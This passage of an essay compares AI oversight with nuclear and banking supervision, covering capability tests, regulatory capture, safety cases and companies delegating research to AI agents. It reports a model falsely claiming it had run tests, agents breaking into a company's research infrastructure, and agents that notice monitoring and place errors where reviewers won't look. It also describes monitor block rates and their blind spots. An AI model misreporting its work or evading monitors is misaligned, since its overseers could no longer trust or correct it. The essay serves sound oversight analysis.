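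The comparison with banks has weak points, some of which the essay concedes. Banking and nuclear power are intensively supervised, but that does not prove the supervision works well. Both industries also have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and AI has no equivalent. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that supervisors had studied banks one at a time and neglected the risks that spread between them. Still, there is a strong case for watching AI development as well as release, and periodic tests cannot do this.

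### Commissioning a test of a dangerous capability

Suppose a public body wants to know whether a new model can break into a company's computer network without human help, and hires a specialist firm to find out.

The public body's staff must first realise they need the test. The AI company may already have published a reassuring result, but for an earlier version of the model, or for one without the software tools that attackers would give it. Someone on the staff has to know that such differences can change the outcome.

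The staff must state in the specification which version of the model the firm will test. A version with its safeguards removed shows what the model can do, while the public version shows what an ordinary user could get from it. The staff must also decide what tools, time and computing power the model gets and how well defended the network is. If they give the model an hour and a real attacker would give it a week, its failure in the test will be very little evidence that the attack would fail.

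Setting standards for the test means deciding what counts as a break-in and how many attempts the model gets, and finding out how skilled people perform on the same network. The tasks should not have appeared in the model's training data, or the model may just reproduce a solution from it. The public body also has to ask whether the testing firm earns money from the AI company or does research with it, the sort of tie the IAEA lists for nuclear experts.

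At an agreed point during the work, the staff should pause to read records of some failed attempts. The model may have failed because a tool was broken, it refused to take part or it recognised the exercise as a test, none of which would show that it lacks the skill. The testing firm will have to talk to the AI company about access, and an official should keep track of those conversations in case the company tries to narrow the test.

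Suppose the report then says that the model failed all 40 attempts. A reviewer needs some statistics to interpret this. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is 1%, the chance of 40 failures in a row is about 67% (0.99^40). An attacker who could make 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. So a model with this result could still be quite useful to a patient attacker, and the summary may not mention this.

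Accepting the report means deciding how far to rely on it. The testing firm can say how often the model broke in, but the public body must judge whether that is too dangerous and answer for that judgement. The European Commission could use the result to demand safeguards, while the British institute could only try to persuade the company. Staff at either body could do most of these tasks without being able to build the whole test, but someone who had never run one would probably miss the broken tool.

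### Pay, knowledge and capture

Governments may be unable to hire such people because AI companies pay far more, but Wills argues that a government can offer the chance to serve the public and make decisions that matter. The UK institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies, so this appeal works for some, though it may not keep them for long. A small team that loses its only specialist in a subject has the same problem that British Energy had with graphite.

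Even a well-paid official will know less about a model than the people who trained it. Wills points out that supervision is well established in other fields where companies know more than the government, such as aviation and medicines. An overseer must be able to judge the company's evidence, which takes less knowledge than producing the model. The harder problem is that officials depend on the company to select and organise that evidence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that there is far too much evidence for supervisors to read in full. They can ask for raw records and repeat a few randomly chosen tests, but only if they have the legal right to the records and the skill to run the tests.

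Some scholars would avoid the problem by licensing private organisations to check AI companies against safety goals that the state sets. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that companies would have a conflict of interest if they chose their own auditors. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. Both plans would still need expert officials, either to judge whether the private checkers are good or to decide how much cover a company needs.

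Capture is the more serious objection to supervision. Officials who spend years with one company may come to share its outlook, or may go easy on it in the hope of a job there. Supervisors' discretion adds to the risk. So does secrecy, because supervisors promise confidentiality in return for information, and outsiders cannot easily check the supervisors' work. Hiring from the companies brings in people who already have the industry's outlook and may own stock in the companies.

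In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a longer article on the same proposal, Wills lists remedies that include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, a ban of several years on working for a company they supervised, and outside review of their work. These remedies would deprive an AI supervisor of some of its expertise, so the LessWrong essay is too optimistic in suggesting that it could simply borrow them. When an official moves to supervise another company, the team loses the detailed knowledge that justified making it permanent. A ban of several years would also keep a researcher out of most of the best jobs in a field with so few leading companies, and many would refuse to join on those terms. Governments could pay former officials during a shorter ban, and could forbid new officials to keep shares or to work on their old employer's models.

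A regulator that refused to hire from the companies could still be captured. The Japanese commission blamed NISA's capture partly on its lack of expertise. Officials who cannot check what a company tells them are easy for that company to influence, even if they have never worked there.

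## AI companies as customers of outside evaluators and AI agents

An AI company is in much the same position as a licensee. It decides whether to train, use and release a model, and relies on others' work to do so. External evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, look for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Inside the company, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) write code and run experiments. Both evaluators and agents can count as suppliers, even when an evaluator charges no fee.

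ONR wrote its requirement for firms and people, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy, which appears to have no established source. The nearest published comparisons are between safety cases for AI models and those for reactors. Responsibility is simple to assign, though, because an agent owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so the company has to answer for all its work.

### Specifying a test and acting on the result

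Suppose a company is about to release a coding model and asks an evaluator whether the model reports its own work honestly. Someone at the company has to know that the model may behave differently in a ten-hour task than in a short chat. They also have to tell the evaluator that the company's engineers already run the model with system access that no customer will have. If the company asks only about short sessions with the public version, the evaluator can meet the specification and still miss the riskiest use.

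Suppose an evaluator finds that in 6 of 200 sessions the model claimed to have run tests that it had not run. The company must find out why. Perhaps training rewarded the model for reporting success, in which case the training needs to change. The company could instead train the model on those six cases until it stopped failing them, but the model might still make false claims in other cases, and the test would no longer be reliable for the next model. Only someone who understands the training can tell whether a change fixed the behavior or just improved the score, and evaluators seldom see enough of the training to judge.

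Companies have started to give evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure on-site environment. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a similar plan, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. An embedded assessor, unlike an embedded contractor at a nuclear site, is useful because it stays independent, so the company should not count the assessor's knowledge as its own.

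A customer usually has the right to write the specification, but this is also awkward here because the company has an interest in the answer. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has published four areas it wants assessors to test and asks for time to fix problems before the assessors publish. Both requests are reasonable, but a company could use them to keep evaluators away from its weak points.

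The company may also control what the public learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose the redactions. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot weigh these, so Anthropic's staff are almost the only people who can check whether METR interpreted the evidence correctly.

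AI companies also need to know what a test can no longer measure. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe METR's own evaluations and conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A company that doesn't know this may assume that a model can do no more than the test can measure.

### Who should own the safety case

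An evaluator's report addresses one question about a model, whereas a safety case has to explain why all the evidence together justifies training or releasing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) proposes that the developer write the safety case, that an independent party review it, and that it then go to whoever makes the decision, such as the board or a regulator. In the paper's sketch for a current model, a report from outside testers is one of several pieces of evidence. The developer must also argue which capabilities would be dangerous, and allow for a year of improvement as users find better ways to prompt the model and connect it to tools. Buhl and colleagues want developers to build the internal capacity to write and review safety cases, which is close to ONR's intelligent customer requirement, though they don't use that term.

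Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, objects that safety cases for AI models mostly begin too late. The developer builds a model, tests it and then argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights are only one step. The paper also faults a published template that supports the claim of no new cyberattack risk with evidence but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. It warns that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made.

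If they are right, the company has to own the safety case. An outside firm brought in a month before release cannot explain decisions made a year earlier if nobody recorded the reasons. The firm could still draft parts of the document, as contractors do for reactors, as long as the company's own staff can defend those parts to the board.

The aircraft comparison is less helpful for deciding what the record should contain. Engineers know which design choices make a wing stronger, but an AI company often does not know which training choice made a model more honest. Even with a complete record, the company may have to base most of its argument on the final tests.

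OpenAI has moved towards the engineers' position. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

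### How much research companies delegate to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) has some of the best figures on delegation to AI agents. The company estimated that when its researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day.

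Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. A nuclear licensee can usually assume that an engineer who does hard calculations well can also do related, easier ones. An AI company using agents has to learn separately how well they do each kind of task. OpenAI's researchers seem to be learning this, since the mix of tasks they delegated also changed, and better choices of task may explain part of the rise in success.

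People were still supervising AI agents closely in the first half of the year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report from September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, so this figure also depends on work supplied by AI.

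Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervises. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its internal records. Claude then studied how staff did each task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. No task was fully autonomous.

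### Judging research that has no score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that efforts to automate research focus mostly on fields with a clear measure of success, such as mathematics and software engineering. Once people have chosen a good measure, they have specified much of the task, and anyone checking the agents can see whether the score has improved.

Much safety research has no such score, and somebody has to judge whether a project is worth doing. Baig and colleagues tested whether models can make this judgment. They used Claude to write 135 research proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two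 proposals at least two points apart.

Other researchers' scores matched that choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

Claude wrote each proposal to answer a question, such as why defences that did well in tests failed against real attacks. Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions. But when both answered the same question, Fable 5 and other models tended to prefer the one that answered it more directly, even though the instructions told them not to focus on this. This is like checking work on a nuclear plant against the specification while neglecting what the plant needs.

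The human standard is weaker than the 77% suggests. Before Baig and colleagues introduced discussion and selected the confident judgements, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The benchmark therefore covers the clearer cases, and it measures agreement, which can differ from correctness. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Because there are only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten percentage points. The results are a good reason not to let a model choose a company's safety research yet. They also suggest that a company should ask several experts, and have them discuss their views with each other, before it relies on human judgement.

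### What a machine-checked proof leaves to the customer

In mathematics and some kinds of software, a computer can check the agents' work completely. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, a day after releasing a large batch, because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, is very good at catching such errors.

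Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with a partner called Theorem. Such proofs used to take years of expert work, including 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system. A customer with a proof checker can accept a proof without following Claude's reasoning, but no nuclear licensee can do the same with a model of a burst pipe.

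Someone still has to check what the proof establishes. Suppose it shows only that a software library cannot cause a memory-error crash in programs that do one thing at a time, in a single "thread", on any input up to a set size. An engineer who wants to use the library has to ask whether real inputs will be longer and whether the product runs several threads at once. The proof also doesn't show that the library returns correct answers. And if the agent fixed a bug before writing the proof, the proof gives no assurance to a company still running the old code.

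Machine-checked proof is therefore the best case for ONR's lower standard of expertise, which does not require the customer to be able to do the analysis. Machine checking reduces the skill needed to accept work but makes skill in specifying it more important, because a checker will pass a correct proof of a useless property. It also applies to only a small part of AI safety. For example, nobody yet knows how to state "this model is honest" in a form that a computer could prove.

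### Whether the checkers keep their skill

NII believed that experts lose their judgement if they stop doing the work, but it gave no evidence of how fast. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides some controlled evidence about learning with AI. In the experiment, 52 software developers, most of them junior, worked on tasks with a Python library they did not know, and a random half had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The assisted group was slightly faster at the tasks, but the difference could have been chance.

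How developers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things scored much better than those who had it do the task, but developers chose their own approach, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The experiment covered a single session with unfamiliar material, so it is evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill, but not that it makes experienced people lose a skill they already have.

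A medical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), addresses that question more directly. It covered experienced doctors in four Polish centres that introduced an AI aid for spotting precancerous growths. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found such growths in about 28% of patients before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients or the workload may have changed. Together, the two studies make NII's belief more credible, but they don't show how much practice an AI researcher needs.

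AI companies have reason to take it seriously. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions, as OpenAI reported in September. The agents save a lot of time, but newer staff lose a chance to watch an expert find a fault. At Anthropic, human review now limits how fast the company can use the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A company short of reviewers will be tempted to have them read less carefully, which would take away one of the few kinds of practice they have left.

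AI companies may then be tempted to cut staff. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. British Energy replaced staff with contractors and only later worked out which experts it could not do without. An AI company could avoid that mistake by listing the subjects in which it needs people who can judge the agents' work, and by having those people regularly do some of that work themselves.

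### A supplier that might deceive

The analogy has a more serious weakness. Licensees expect contractors to make mistakes, cut corners and sometimes keep quiet about a change, as someone did with the concrete at Olkiluoto, but they do not normally expect a contractor to pursue a hidden aim while working out how to pass inspection. An AI company cannot rule this out with its agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The incident shows that agents can act against the company they work for, although breaking into a system is different from lying to a reviewer.

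Some ordinary rules of supervision are less reliable for AI agents. ONR lets a licensee watch a contractor less closely if the contractor has a good record, but a good record is weaker evidence about an agent that can tell when people are watching it. A second opinion from a copy of the same model is also weaker evidence, because both copies may share the same fault. Reviewers can find honest errors by checking a sample of the work, but they may miss the errors of a deceptive agent, which would put them where it expected nobody to look.

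Supporters of AI monitoring can reply that the checkers also use AI. Anthropic's agents made over a billion decisions in August 2026, too many for people to read. One monitoring system checked actions before they happened and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reported. Another reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to human reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track figures like these so that others can see whether oversight keeps up with automation.

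The reply is right that people could not do this job unaided, but on those numbers a person sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000 and depends on the monitor to pick the right one. The figures also include only what the monitors caught. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong, and the company can find out which only by testing the monitor on bad behaviour that its staff have prepared. TASTE gives another reason for caution, since models may be able to recognise a dangerous command and still be poor judges of the quality of safety research.

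AI tools change what the company's experts do more than they reduce the need for experts. Monitors can do most of the reading, but the experts have to know what a harmful action would look like, test whether the monitors find it, and investigate when two systems disagree. If an AI company gave those jobs to agents too, nobody there would be able to tell whether its suppliers were deceiving it.
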